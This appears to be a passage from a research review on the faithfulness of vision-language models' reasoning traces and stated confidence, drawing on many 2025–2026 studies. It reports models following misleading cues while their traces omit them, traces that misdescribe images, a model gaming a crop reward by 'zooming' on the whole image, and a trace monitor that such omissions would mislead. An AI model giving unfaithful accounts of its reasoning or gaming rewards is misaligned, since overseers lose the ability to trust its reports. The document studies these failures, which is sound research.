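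Several judges may do better than one, but only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each miss 20% of errors independently, a majority vote misses about 10%. If they all miss the same 20%, the vote misses them too. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested three judges on text-only reasoning with faulty steps inserted. All three caught the fault in 79.8% of examples, and in 40 others only GPT-4.1 missed it. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) describes a committee of vision-language models that voted on which parts of an answer were hallucinated and came first in three of the four languages in a competition. Edited images like those in *SPD-Faith Bench* are a better safeguard than voting because the experimenter already knows what changed.

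### From the trace to the answer

Sometimes a trace conflicts with the answer. *Seeing vs. Believing* (2026), which studied open models on counter-intuitive scenes, describes traces that reach the correct answer before the model gives the opposite one. *TRAPSBench* (2026) examined failures on questions that could not be answered from the image. In 17% to 24% of the sampled traces from models with reasoning switched on, the trace expressed doubt about the visual evidence but the final output gave a definite answer.

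A reader can catch a conflict between a model's written reasoning, or trace, and its answer. When the two agree, a tester has to alter the trace and see whether the answer changes. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two open models that can zoom in on an image while they reason. Each zoom adds an enlarged crop to the trace, which therefore contains both text and pictures.

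To corrupt the text, GPT-4o inserted one mistake that pointed to a wrong option, for example by changing an object's colour. To corrupt the pictures, the researchers replaced each crop with one from a different part of the image. They kept the other half of the trace fixed and calculated

$$\text{effect}=\text{accuracy after corruption}-\text{accuracy before}$$

On V\* Bench, which asks about small details in high-resolution images, the effects in percentage points were:

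| Model | Text corrupted | Crops corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −13.09 | −1.05 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −8.20 | −1.64 |

Corrupting the crops had effects too small to distinguish from chance. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignored the visual evidence in their traces.

That conclusion is reasonable for the crops but not for the image, because the model still had the full picture. A model that could make out a green cart in the original photograph did not need the crop. Similarly, a model that still answers "green" after someone writes "black" into its trace may have gone back to the image, which is what a user would want. An answer that survives corruption shows that the corrupted part was unnecessary, but the model may still have used visual evidence.

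A tester could find out what the answer depends on by changing the cart's colour in the full image, the crop and the text, one at a time, and checking when the answer changes to match. This would also make the comparison between text and crops fairer. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the false sentences supported a particular wrong option, whereas the misplaced crops mostly removed useful information. The text also stayed fixed when the crop changed, so it still contained anything the model had already written down from the original crop.

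An answer that does change is not conclusive either, as Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond What They Say*. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B 50 recoloured photographs with misleading hints, and supplied different text for it to continue from:

| Text supplied | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The model's trace written with the hints | 3 of 50 |
| Its trace written without the hints | 30 of 50 |
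| Only its answer from the run without hints | 38 of 50 |
| Its trace written without the hints, with the answer removed | 1 of 50 |

The trace written without hints helped a great deal, but the answer alone helped more. The experiment shows that changing the trace can change the model's answer simply by suggesting a different one. The mistakes that Liu and colleagues inserted, which favoured a wrong option, may have worked in the same way. The experiment doesn't show that informative visual reasoning is useless, because removing the answer from the trace left mostly generic text.

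### Rewarding better crops

Liu and colleagues blame the models' weak use of crops on a training reward that encouraged them to include crops, whether or not those crops showed anything relevant. To test this, they trained comparable models under different rewards and had GPT-4o try to answer V\* Bench questions from the crops alone. The crops were sufficient for 28.8% of the questions when models were rewarded for correct answers and proper formatting, but only 7.9% when the reward also encouraged zooming itself.

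Their proposed reward is

$$r=r_{\text{acc}}+r_{\text{format}}+\alpha\, r_s\, r_m$$

Here $r_{\text{acc}}$ rewards a correct answer and $r_{\text{format}}$ the required format. The term $r_s$ is 1 if another model can answer correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. The term $r_m$ is larger when the crops are smaller than the average across several attempts at the same question, and $\alpha$, set to 0.5, weights the visual part. The size term was essential because, without it, the model learned to "zoom in" on the entire image, usually twice.

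With the full reward, the new model's crops were sufficient for 75.9% of V\* Bench questions, compared with 41.0% for Pixel-Reasoner. But on questions about several objects in the largest images, its crops were sufficient only 24.2% of the time, compared with 26.3% for Pixel-Reasoner. GPT-4o's verdicts on sufficiency matched human labels about 91% of the time, though less often for questions about several objects.

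Better crops help someone check the model's work, but the new training did not clearly make the model rely more on the crops relative to the text. After the training, corrupting the crops lowered accuracy on V\* Bench by 3.66 points, up from 1.64, and corrupting the text lowered it by 17.80 points, up from 8.20. Corrupting the crops still had about a fifth of the effect of corrupting the text. Liu and colleagues also found no consistent relationship between crop quality and answer accuracy.

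### Whether models name the cues they follow

Another way to test the second link is to add something that shouldn't affect the answer and see whether the trace mentions it. Rahimiakbar and colleagues asked models for the colour of a polygon and, without changing the polygon, added a cue endorsing a wrong answer, either as marks on the image or as a written suggestion. They call it a silent failure when the model chooses the endorsed wrong answer without mentioning any of the cues.

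Their main comparison used 50 pictures on which Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right without any cue:

| Misleading cues | Chose the endorsed answer | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on the image | 44 (88%) | 40 (80%) |
| Marks and written suggestion | 49 (98%) | 6 (12%) |

Adding the written suggestion made the model's traces mention the cues more often, but its answers got slightly worse. A monitor that counted only failures where the trace didn't mention the cue would have recorded a large improvement. Three of the four open models showed this pattern on the polygons.

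Even the traces that seemed open about the cues were often incomplete. Of the 49 traces that led to the endorsed answer in the second condition, 35 mentioned only the written suggestion and just eight mentioned the marks on the image. The model may have failed to recognise the marks as a cue, or it may have recognised them and left them out, but the experiment can't show which.

Asking a model to acknowledge cues didn't reliably stop it from giving the wrong answers they endorsed. When a prompt told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues, the number of times it followed a cue without saying so fell from six to none on 40 matched polygon pictures, but it still chose the endorsed wrong answer on 39 of them. On recoloured photographs, the same prompt raised the rate of endorsed wrong answers from 83.1% to 95.4%.

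The researchers also ran small tests of newer models with both cues present. The BLINK questions come from the artistic style and visual similarity parts of a broader visual perception benchmark.

| Model | Task | Chose the endorsed wrong answer | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | BLINK | 19 of 22 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Polygons | 12 of 34 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Recoloured photographs | 0 of 48 | 0 |
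| Claude Haiku 5.5 | BLINK | 19 of 21 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Polygons | 15 of 36 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Recoloured photographs | 2 of 49 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Polygons | 20 of 42 | 0 |

These samples are too small and the procedures too varied to rank the models, but they show that silent failures still occur in 2026 models. They also show that the same model can follow cues on almost every question in one task and on none in another.

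### What an unmentioned cue proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace that leaves out a cue may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any short account of a model's computation has to omit things. They tested text-only models with three kinds of hint: a suggestion attributed to a Stanford professor, an answer hidden in metadata, and black squares marking an option. In their three smaller models, at least 80% of the traces that followed a hint didn't mention it.

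Some of these traces passed other tests of faithfulness. When the researchers replaced the whole trace with three dots, the answer changed in up to 60% of cases, depending on the model and hint. So the trace had contributed to those answers even though it didn't mention the hint. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) concludes from such disagreements that each test is a proxy with its own assumptions, because nobody can observe a model's reasoning process directly. Whether a trace counts as faithful can therefore depend on which test the researcher chooses.

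Zaman and Srivastava then sampled many traces for each question. If a hint is missing only because the trace is a selective summary, they reasoned, it should turn up in some of the other samples. For $n$ traces that follow the hint, of which $c$ mention it, the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen traces mentions it is

$$\text{faithful@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With the professor's suggestion, the chance that at least one of the sampled traces mentioned the hint reached almost 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B at $k=16$. This helps little if a user reads only one trace, since the figure would be 0.88 even if each trace had just a one-in-eight chance of mentioning the hint. In the small models, extra samples made hardly any difference for the metadata and the black squares. By Zaman and Srivastava's reasoning, incompleteness is therefore a weaker explanation for traces that omit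 the black squares, which are the closest of the three hints to marks on an image.

Their final test asks whether a hint can influence the answer through a trace that never mentions it. They took the question without the hint and swapped in the trace that the model had written with the hint:

$$\mathrm{NIE}=\mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the question without the hint, $c$ is the trace written without the hint, $c_h$ is the trace written with it, and $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer. The natural indirect effect (NIE) was above zero in all three small models when the hint was the professor's suggestion, so these traces were not merely justifications added afterwards. But the positive NIE doesn't show that the reasoning in the traces affected the final answer, because some traces include an answer partway through, and Rahimiakbar and colleagues' experiment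 shows that a stated answer can be enough to change the final one.

Zaman and Srivastava also used a weak judge to detect mentions of the hint, with 36% precision and 31% recall. Their findings held when they repeated the test with three dots, and the one that makes the model unlearn single reasoning steps, on traces that contained none of the hint's words.

Their argument is convincing for a trace that leaves something out, but less so for one that contains a false claim about the image. In one of Rahimiakbar and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly reported a purple polygon when there was no cue, but reported a red one when marks on the image pointed to "red". Leaving out the marks might count as incompleteness, but describing the purple polygon as red was false.

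## What faithfulness of stated confidence requires

When a trace calls a purple polygon red, anyone with the picture can see the error. A stated confidence of 90% is harder to check, because researchers disagree about what the figure should match. Candidates include the model's success rate, its internal uncertainty, the evidence in the image and the quality of the reasoning, and a figure can match one of these but not the others.

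### Five conditions

The table lists five conditions that stated confidence might have to meet, starting with the easiest to test. The examples of image and reasoning dependence use the graph task, in which the model finds the largest flow through a network.

| Condition | Requirement | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | At each level of confidence, that share of the answers is correct | 90% on a group of answers of which 90% are right | 90% on a group of which 60% are right |
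| Ranking | Right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones | 95% on right answers, 85% on wrong ones | 80% on every answer |
| Internal match | The figure equals the model's internal confidence in that answer | 70%, when 14 of 20 repeated runs give the same answer | 95%, when 14 of 20 runs give the same answer |
| Image dependence | The figure rises and falls with the relevant evidence in the image | Falls from 90% to 50% when a smudge hides a capacity that limits the flow | Stays at 90% despite the smudge |
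| Reasoning dependence | The figure rises and falls with the soundness of the reasoning behind the answer | Falls when a tester puts a wrong sum into the trace | Stays the same with the wrong sum |

A tester can measure calibration and ranking with only a list of answers, each with its stated confidence and whether it was right. To check whether stated confidence matches the model's internal confidence, the tester also needs repeated runs or access to the model's probabilities or internal vectors. Image dependence and reasoning dependence concern the confidence the model would have stated given a different image or different reasoning, so the tester has to alter the image or the reasoning trace.

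Calibration and ranking are more closely connected than the example of a constant 80% suggests. A model that is perfectly calibrated at every confidence level is right more often when it reports higher confidence. It therefore ranks right answers above wrong ones better than chance (an AUROC above 0.5), unless it always reports the same confidence. A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not guarantee this, because errors within a bin can cancel out. A model can also rank answers well but be poorly calibrated.

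Confidence scores that separate correct answers from wrong ones better than chance may still not be good enough. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its errors to 5% by declining doubtful questions, it would have to give up 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still lose about 28%. Most AUROCs in the studies of factual questions they reviewed were between 0.70 and 0.85.

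### Matching the model's internal uncertainty

Some researchers call confidence faithful if it matches the model's own uncertainty, whether or not the answer is right. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, defined this property for language models answering questions without images. They argue that a model that is equally likely to give two contradictory answers should not state one of them flatly. Their score for a response is

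$$F=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big|\mathrm{dec}(A_n)-\mathrm{conf}(A_n)\big|$$

Here $A_1,\dots,A_N$ are the claims in the response. The decisiveness of a claim, $\mathrm{dec}(A_n)$, is the probability a reader would assign to it, judging only from the response. The model's confidence in the claim, $\mathrm{conf}(A_n)$, is the share of 20 further answers that do not contradict it. If a response includes the claim that Barack Obama was born in 1961, and 14 of the 20 further answers do not contradict it, the model's confidence is 0.7. Stating the year without a hedge gets a faithfulness score of 0.7, while a hedge that readers take to mean 70% gets a score of 1.

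In a test of five GPT and Gemini models of the time, none hedged when given an ordinary prompt, even when their repeated answers varied a lot. The score used to compare them gives each level of internal confidence equal weight, so a model that never hedges scores about 0.5. These models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking them to express uncertainty helped a little, with a best score of 0.70, but they often hedged when their answers were stable and worded them confidently when they varied.

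A model that stated 50% confidence in every claim would have scored higher than all of them. If internal confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, its average distance from 0.5 is 0.25, which gives a score of 0.75. Although the score compares stated and internal confidence answer by answer, a model can still score well on average when its stated confidence never varies. A tester should therefore also check that stated confidence rises with internal confidence.

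Later models did not do much better on questions without images. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on ten datasets. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 with an ordinary prompt, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple requests to express uncertainty. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a model on its own sampled answers with hedges added. The method aims to change how the model expresses its answers but not how often it gives each one, so a model can become more faithful in this sense without becoming more accurate.

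However, internal uncertainty is not a single quantity, and estimates of it can disagree. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments on Gemma 3 27B, six measures based on token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the vectors just after the answer explained 38%. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) likewise describes stated confidence and a calibrated measure of confidence as partly independent, "lossy readouts of a richer internal representation". A stated confidence of 70% could match one estimate but not another, so anyone who says a model's confidence matches its internal uncertainty has to specify the measure.

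Sometimes a model's internal vectors contain a signal that its answers hardly reflect. *TRAPSBench* contains 1,404 pairs of physics videos in which a single change makes the outcome impossible to determine. Simple classifiers could tell from the models' internal vectors whether a question was answerable, with an AUROC of up to 0.91. But the best of 16 vision-language models scored only 0.292 on a measure that requires both answering correctly when the outcome is clear and abstaining when it is not. Shifting the vectors in one layer could also induce or suppress abstention, so this kind of signal can affect behaviour.

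Miao and Ungar (2026, *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*) found a similar separation in text-only models with seven to eight billion parameters. One direction in a model's internal vectors predicted how often its answers would be right, and another, almost at right angles to the first, predicted its stated confidence. They conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but fails to use it when stating its confidence.

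Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion. They trained the first classifier on whether answers were right, so it shows what a researcher who knows the right answers can extract, which may differ from any uncertainty the model itself uses. Two directions at right angles can also give correlated readings if the vectors tend to vary along both together. Still, the researchers greatly improved calibration by shifting the stated confidence to match the estimate of accuracy, so the information was at least usable.

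### How the conditions support and conflict with one another

If stated confidence always equals internal confidence, the two are equally well calibrated, rank answers equally well, and respond to the image in the same way. The match between them is therefore useful to a hospital only to the extent that internal confidence is useful.

A model with overconfident internals cannot meet both calibration and internal match. Let $U$ be its internal confidence and $C$ its stated confidence. If $C=U$ for every answer, then

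$$P(\text{correct}\mid C=c)=P(\text{correct}\mid U=c)$$

Calibration requires the left side to equal $c$, which is possible only if the right side also equals $c$. For example, a model that misreads certain digits the same way each time might give the same answer in 19 of 20 repeated runs on a group of images, even though only 60% of its answers are right. To match the agreement between its runs, the model would have to report 95% confidence, but to be calibrated it would have to report 60%.

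Yona and colleagues (2026) call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only better knowledge can fix them. In their account, "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer again. They see this as an advantage because a model can meet the standard without solving the harder problem of telling which of its stable answers are true. But a doctor who reads "95% confident" will take it to mean that the answer is probably right, so a faithful 95% would be worse for that doctor than a figure adjusted to 60%.

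Faithfulness and calibration conflict less if stated confidence only has to depend on internal confidence, not equal it. A developer could measure how often answers are right at each level of internal confidence and have the system state that figure instead. For example, if answers with 95% internal confidence are right 60% of the time, the system would state 60%. As long as higher internal confidence never converts to lower stated confidence, the new figures are calibrated, preserve the ranking of the answers and still reflect the model's internal state. The developer would have to repeat the measurement for a new kind of image, because 95% internal confidence might correspond to a different accuracy there.

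Existing calibration methods differ in how they affect faithfulness. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues tested three of them on four models, again using questions without images. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's probabilities with a single fitted number, changed the faithfulness score by between −0.04 and +0.09. The other two methods lowered it from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. The size of that drop is doubtful, because even the worst possible hedging would score about 0.2 if every level of internal confidence counted equally. Scores as low as 0.10 suggest that some levels were missing.

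Stated confidence can also match a model's internal confidence without depending on the image, or depend on the image without matching. For example, a model might diagnose pneumonia in 19 of 20 runs from the wording of the question alone and report 95% confidence. That figure matches its internal confidence, although the X-ray played no part. Another model might report lower confidence for every grainy image, even when the grain does not affect its answers. Its stated confidence then depends on the image but no longer matches how stable its answers are.

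A model's stated confidence can respond to the image and still be poorly calibrated. A model that reports 99% confidence on clear images and 95% on blurred ones is correct to lower its confidence when the image is blurred. But if it is right on only 90% of the clear images and 40% of the blurred ones, both figures are too high, the second by 55 percentage points.

A model's stated confidence can also respond to the image without responding to the reasoning. In the graph task, a model might base its confidence on how sharp the numbers look, even if it added the wrong two. Conversely, its confidence might follow a trace full of invented details, rising when the trace sounds precise and falling when it sounds doubtful. That confidence depends on the reasoning but not on the image, because the reasoning itself does not depend on the image.

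### A model that reads its confidence off a label

Suppose the invented hospital now sends each of its 800 clear and 200 blurred images with a line of text labelling the image quality "good" or "poor". Like models A and B, a new model is right on 90% of the clear images and 40% of the blurred ones. It reports 90% confidence when the label is "good" or missing, and 40% when the label is "poor". It uses the image to choose its answer, but only the label to choose its confidence. The hospital still accepts answers with at least 70% confidence.

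| Labels | ECE | AUROC | Answers accepted | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0 | 0.75 | 800 | 80 |
| "Good" on half of the blurred images | 0.05 | 0.63 | 900 | 140 |
| Missing from every image | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1,000 | 200 |
| All swapped | 0.50 | 0.25 | 200 | 120 |

With correct labels, the model is perfectly calibrated and ranks its answers usefully. It still fails image dependence, because blurring an image without changing its label would leave the stated confidence at 90%. With swapped labels, its confidence is worse than useless, because the hospital accepts only the blurred images and refers all the clear ones.

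The example also shows that the idea of an internal match is ambiguous. The model's repeated answers might agree about 90% of the time on clear images and 40% of the time on blurred ones. As long as the labels were right, its stated confidence would then equal its internal confidence and get a perfect score on the measure Yona and colleagues proposed in 2024, even though the figure came from the label. In the 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues warn that a model could learn a simple rule of this kind, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something rare. To rule this out, a tester would have to change the model's internal uncertainty and check that the stated figure changes with it.

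A model can reasonably use a quality label as evidence, just as a radiologist would take seriously a technician's note about a poor scan. Ignoring a reliable label would waste information, but the model should not use the label alone. If an image labeled "good" is visibly blurred, confidence should fall. Image dependence should therefore mean that stated confidence still varies with the image when the label and the rest of the prompt stay fixed.

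The model's ECE and AUROC would have exposed the problem if the hospital had tested it with missing and incorrect labels, but someone would have had to think of this failure in advance and include enough examples. As with the camera that printed its name on blurred images, changing the label and the image separately would show which one the stated confidence depends on.

Real models could learn a similar shortcut without any label. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* that a vision-language model could achieve a low ECE by learning how often it is right at each level of difficulty, without checking its perception or reasoning in a particular case.

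### Stated confidence as testimony

*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models* (ICML 2026) takes a more radical view of what stated confidence requires. It argues that a statement like "I'm 95% sure" is testimony, like a witness's report, and that whether to trust it depends on what the witness perceived and the reasons given. On this view, judging the statement by calibration, as if it were an instrument reading, is a category error.

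The paper proposes three norms for this kind of testimony. The first is sensitivity to defeaters, meaning evidence that undermines the grounds for a claim. A witness who identified a driver should become less certain on learning that the windscreen was dirty, but not because someone keeps asking "Are you sure?" The second norm links confidence to reasons, so a model that says an object is half hidden should report less certainty than it would with a clear view. The third is coherence across modalities. A model would presumably breach it by reporting 95% confidence both in what a scan shows and in a written report that contradicts the scan.

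These norms partly overlap with image dependence and reasoning dependence. Sensitivity to defeaters is broader than image dependence because a defeater can also arrive as text. It also requires confidence to stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. A frontier model failed a related test by changing more than half of its answers when Felizzi and colleagues told it to reconsider without giving it any argument.

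The paper illustrates its argument with a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 image-classification items. The conditions were noise, partial covering of the image, a challenge in text, and pressure without any argument. The model gave specific visual reasons, but under mild degradation its confidence stayed near the maximum even as the evidence it cited weakened. According to the paper, average calibration reveals the model's overconfidence but not the disconnect between its confidence and its reasons.

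Thirty items are enough to show that this failure can occur, but too few to show how common it is. If mild noise reduced a model's accuracy from 95% to 85%, the model would get about three more of 30 images wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. High confidence may also be justified if the noise barely affects accuracy. The test covers one model and one kind of task, so it is weak evidence about medical scans, charts or other models.

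### Whether decisions need more than good numbers

The strongest reply to the testimony view comes from decision theory. Let $p$ be the probability that an answer is right, $L$ the cost of accepting a wrong answer, and $R$ the cost of referring a case to a doctor who will get it right. Accepting the answer is the better choice when

$$(1-p)\,L\le R,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p\ge 1-\frac{R}{L}$$

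If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a referral, the hospital should accept answers that have at least a 90% chance of being right. To apply this threshold, it needs calibrated confidence scores, but not the model's reasons. Scores that also separate right answers from wrong ones will avoid more referrals.

The charge of a category error also seems too strong, because a report can be testimony and still have a measurable record of success. People can ask a weather forecaster why she gives a 70% chance of rain, and meteorologists have scored such forecasts against the weather since at least Glenn Brier's work in 1950. People also use a witness's record to decide how much to trust the witness.

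The testimony norms cannot replace that record. A model could lower its confidence from 99% to 97% as an image became unreadable and give an accurate reason each time. Its confidence would respond to the evidence and move in the direction its reasons supported, but a hospital that relied on the 97% would accept many wrong answers.

However, the decision rule assumes that $p$ is right for each case. The model with the quality label provides an excellent $p$ until the labels fail. Image dependence and reasoning dependence matter to a decision-maker mainly because they help predict whether calibration and ranking will hold after such a change. Good calibration and ranking may well be enough for a fixed task with regular checks, such as breast-cancer screening, but they are weaker grounds for trusting a general assistant.

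The rule also assumes that a user can only accept or refer, but users often have other choices. The right one can depend on why the model is uncertain, which the confidence number doesn't show. A model might report 60% confidence in the species of a bird because a branch hides the bird's head, or because the model cannot tell two species apart. A second photograph would help in the first case but not in the second.

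### What a number leaves out

Research on stated confidence has concentrated on numbers. Ulmer and colleagues reviewed 53 publications since 2022 and found that 61% of the methods used numerical expressions, while only 19% worked expressions of doubt naturally into the answer. Numbers are easier to extract and score, but a user can't learn from them why a model is uncertain.

A figure can also look more exact than it is. People often round when they are unsure, and listeners usually take "50%" as approximate but "52%" as precise. A model that writes "87%" may therefore seem to have calculated the number when it has not. Words avoid this false precision but can be too vague for a referral rule. In the studies that Ulmer and colleagues cite, people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%.

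The same expression of confidence, in words or numbers, should also mean the same thing from one conversation to the next. To test this, Ulmer and colleagues gave six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same 250 text-only trivia questions in different social settings. In one, the model played an employee trying to impress a boss; in another, it played a suspect facing an interrogator. Calibration varied widely between settings, with errors of up to 44%. A good calibration score from a neutral test prompt may therefore not carry over to a product that gives the model a role.

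Ulmer and colleagues recommend that models explain why they are uncertain and adapt their wording to the listener, since people differ in their prior knowledge and tolerance for risk. Adapting the wording is compatible with calibration if the underlying estimate stays the same. For example, a model may describe a diagnosis differently to a nervous patient and a surgeon, but the probability that the diagnosis is correct is the same for both.

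Explanations of uncertainty have the same problem as reasoning traces, because a plausible reason for doubt may have had no effect on the reported confidence. If a model reports 60% confidence and its explanation is that a branch hides the bird's head, a tester can supply a photograph without the branch. If the confidence stays at 60%, the branch was probably not what kept it low.

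## Testing stated confidence by weakening the image

A tester can also reverse the branch experiment by starting with a clear photograph of the bird, hiding its head, and checking whether the stated confidence falls. Repeating this with many images and several levels of damage shows how the stated confidence changes as the evidence gets worse.

### How the test works

1. The tester picks a set of questions about clear images and records the model's accuracy, stated confidence and internal confidence.
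2. The tester makes several copies of each image, each more blurred, compressed, darkened or masked than the last.
3. The model answers the same questions about every copy, with the same prompt.
4. At each level of damage, the tester compares accuracy with the average of both kinds of confidence, and checks whether right answers still get higher confidence than wrong ones.

Suppose a little blur does no harm in the graph task, but more blur makes the capacities hard to read. The table shows three ways average stated confidence might respond.

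| Blur | Accuracy | Confidence that follows accuracy | Flat confidence | Confidence that follows the blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Mild | 90% | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Strong | 60% | 60% | 90% | 50% |
| Severe | 30% | 30% | 90% | 30% |

Flat confidence is correct at the first two blur levels because mild blur does not reduce the model's accuracy. It is wrong only when accuracy falls. Confidence that falls as blur increases is the most sensitive to image damage, but it is too low when the blur is mild or strong.

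Confidence should not always fall to zero when an image is unreadable, because a guess on a question with four options is right about 25% of the time.

Internal confidence helps to locate a fault. If it falls with accuracy while stated confidence stays flat, the model's probabilities reflect the damage to the image, and the fault is in how the model reports them. If both stay flat as accuracy falls, the probabilities don't reflect the damage either, so reporting them better would not help.

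### Stated and internal confidence in two small models

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, ran this test on Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, two open models with about two billion parameters each. The models were asked to identify the dish in each of 100 food photographs, choosing from four options. Ferdous damaged the photographs with compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation and loss of resolution, each at three strengths. Internal confidence was the average probability of the tokens in the answer.

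Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in all 19 conditions, including the undamaged photographs. This was reasonable for five of the six kinds of damage, because accuracy stayed between 87% and 100%. But in the darkest photographs, accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below chance, while average stated confidence was still 87%. The model's internal confidence fell by only about six percentage points.

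At ranking right answers above wrong ones, though, Qwen2-VL's internal confidence did far better than its stated confidence in most conditions:

| Photographs | Accuracy | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 99% | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Medium low light | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strongest motion blur | 93% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Strongest loss of resolution | 92% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Strongest glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
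| Strongest low light | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The first row is weak evidence because 99% accuracy on 100 photographs means a single error. Its AUROC of 0.92 means only that this wrong answer had lower internal confidence than 92% of the right ones. The next three rows have seven or eight errors each, and their confidence intervals for stated and internal confidence do not overlap. Internal confidence no longer had an advantage in the darkest photographs.

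SmolVLM rarely output a confidence figure. In a pilot with three prompts and five questions, it produced a usable one only once. Its internal confidence had an AUROC of 0.77 on undamaged photographs and 0.54 on the darkest ones, where its accuracy was 42%.

Ferdous applied temperature scaling fitted to clear images, which here turned a stated 90% into about 99%. The ECE fell from 0.090 to 0.002 on undamaged photographs, where accuracy was 99%, but rose from 0.650 to 0.756 on the darkest ones, which were already the worst case. Ferdous therefore recommends checking image quality before the image reaches the model, since a confidence threshold would not catch the errors on dark images.

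The study used one dataset and one confidence prompt per model, and Ferdous concedes that the prompt may partly explain why Qwen2-VL kept giving the same confidence figure. But larger models have shown a similar weakness. According to Ferdous, Borszukovszki and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus remained overconfident as noise, blur and compression increased, and that their ECE rose. The models' developers did not reveal token probabilities, so the earlier study could not compare stated confidence with internal confidence. It did let the models decline to answer, and higher refusal rates were associated with better calibration.

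Internal confidence is sometimes a worse guide than stated confidence. Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, compared the two on undamaged benchmark images. On MMBench, a general test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's internal confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 and its stated confidence 0.46. On the harder MMMU-Pro, stated confidence did better, with an AUROC of 0.72 compared with 0.57 for internal confidence.

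### Rewarding a change in confidence

Training might make confidence more sensitive to the image. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, first added increasing noise to the parts of images that held the key evidence. Accuracy fell sharply, while average confidence hardly changed. They describe that confidence as "self-reported certainty", but the model never states it. It is an internal score, calculated from the token probabilities of the whole response:

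$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_t^{(i)}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $p_t^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th highest probability in the model's vocabulary at position $t$. The experiment therefore gives no direct evidence about figures such as "90%".

The paper is inconsistent about whether a high or low score means high confidence. Its text says that a lower score means higher certainty, but its figures label 17.3 as high confidence and 15.2 as low. The formula supports the figures. With $k=2$, if the model is nearly sure of one token, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the score is about 2.3, because the tiny second probability has a large negative logarithm. If the two tokens are equally likely, the score is about 0.7. The text's description would be right only for $k=1$, and a score of 15 would then mean that even the most likely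 token typically had a probability below one in a million.

Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,936 pairs of original and noised images. Besides rewarding correct answers and proper formatting, they added a reward for confidence:

$$R=\alpha\tanh\big(\beta(C-C')\big)+(2r-1)\,\tilde{C}$$

$C$ is the score with the original image and $C'$ the score with the noised one. The first term rewards the model for a higher score on the original, and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control the term's size and steepness. The second term rewards confidence in right answers and penalizes it in wrong ones, where $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\tilde{C}$ is a rescaled version of $C$.

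After training, the score fell much further when the researchers damaged the images of Math-Vision, a mathematics benchmark:

| Images | Change in score, before training | Change in score, after training | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Noise | −0.32 | −1.39 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Parts covered | −0.24 | −1.13 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Changed viewpoint | +0.09 | −1.29 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
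| Mosaic | +0.11 | −0.86 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

Calibration barely improved. The model's accuracy on Math-Vision also rose with this training, from 23.0% to 26.4%. If the model was overconfident throughout, that rise would account for the whole fall in ECE on the original images. The AUROC on those images rose from 0.55 to 0.59, which is still poor.

The comparison doesn't report how accuracy changed, so the larger score changes are hard to interpret. The first term of the reward increases when the score drops, whether or not the noise made the model less accurate. Training also updated the model only on responses to the original images, so it could have widened the gap by raising the score on clear images instead of lowering it on noisy ones.

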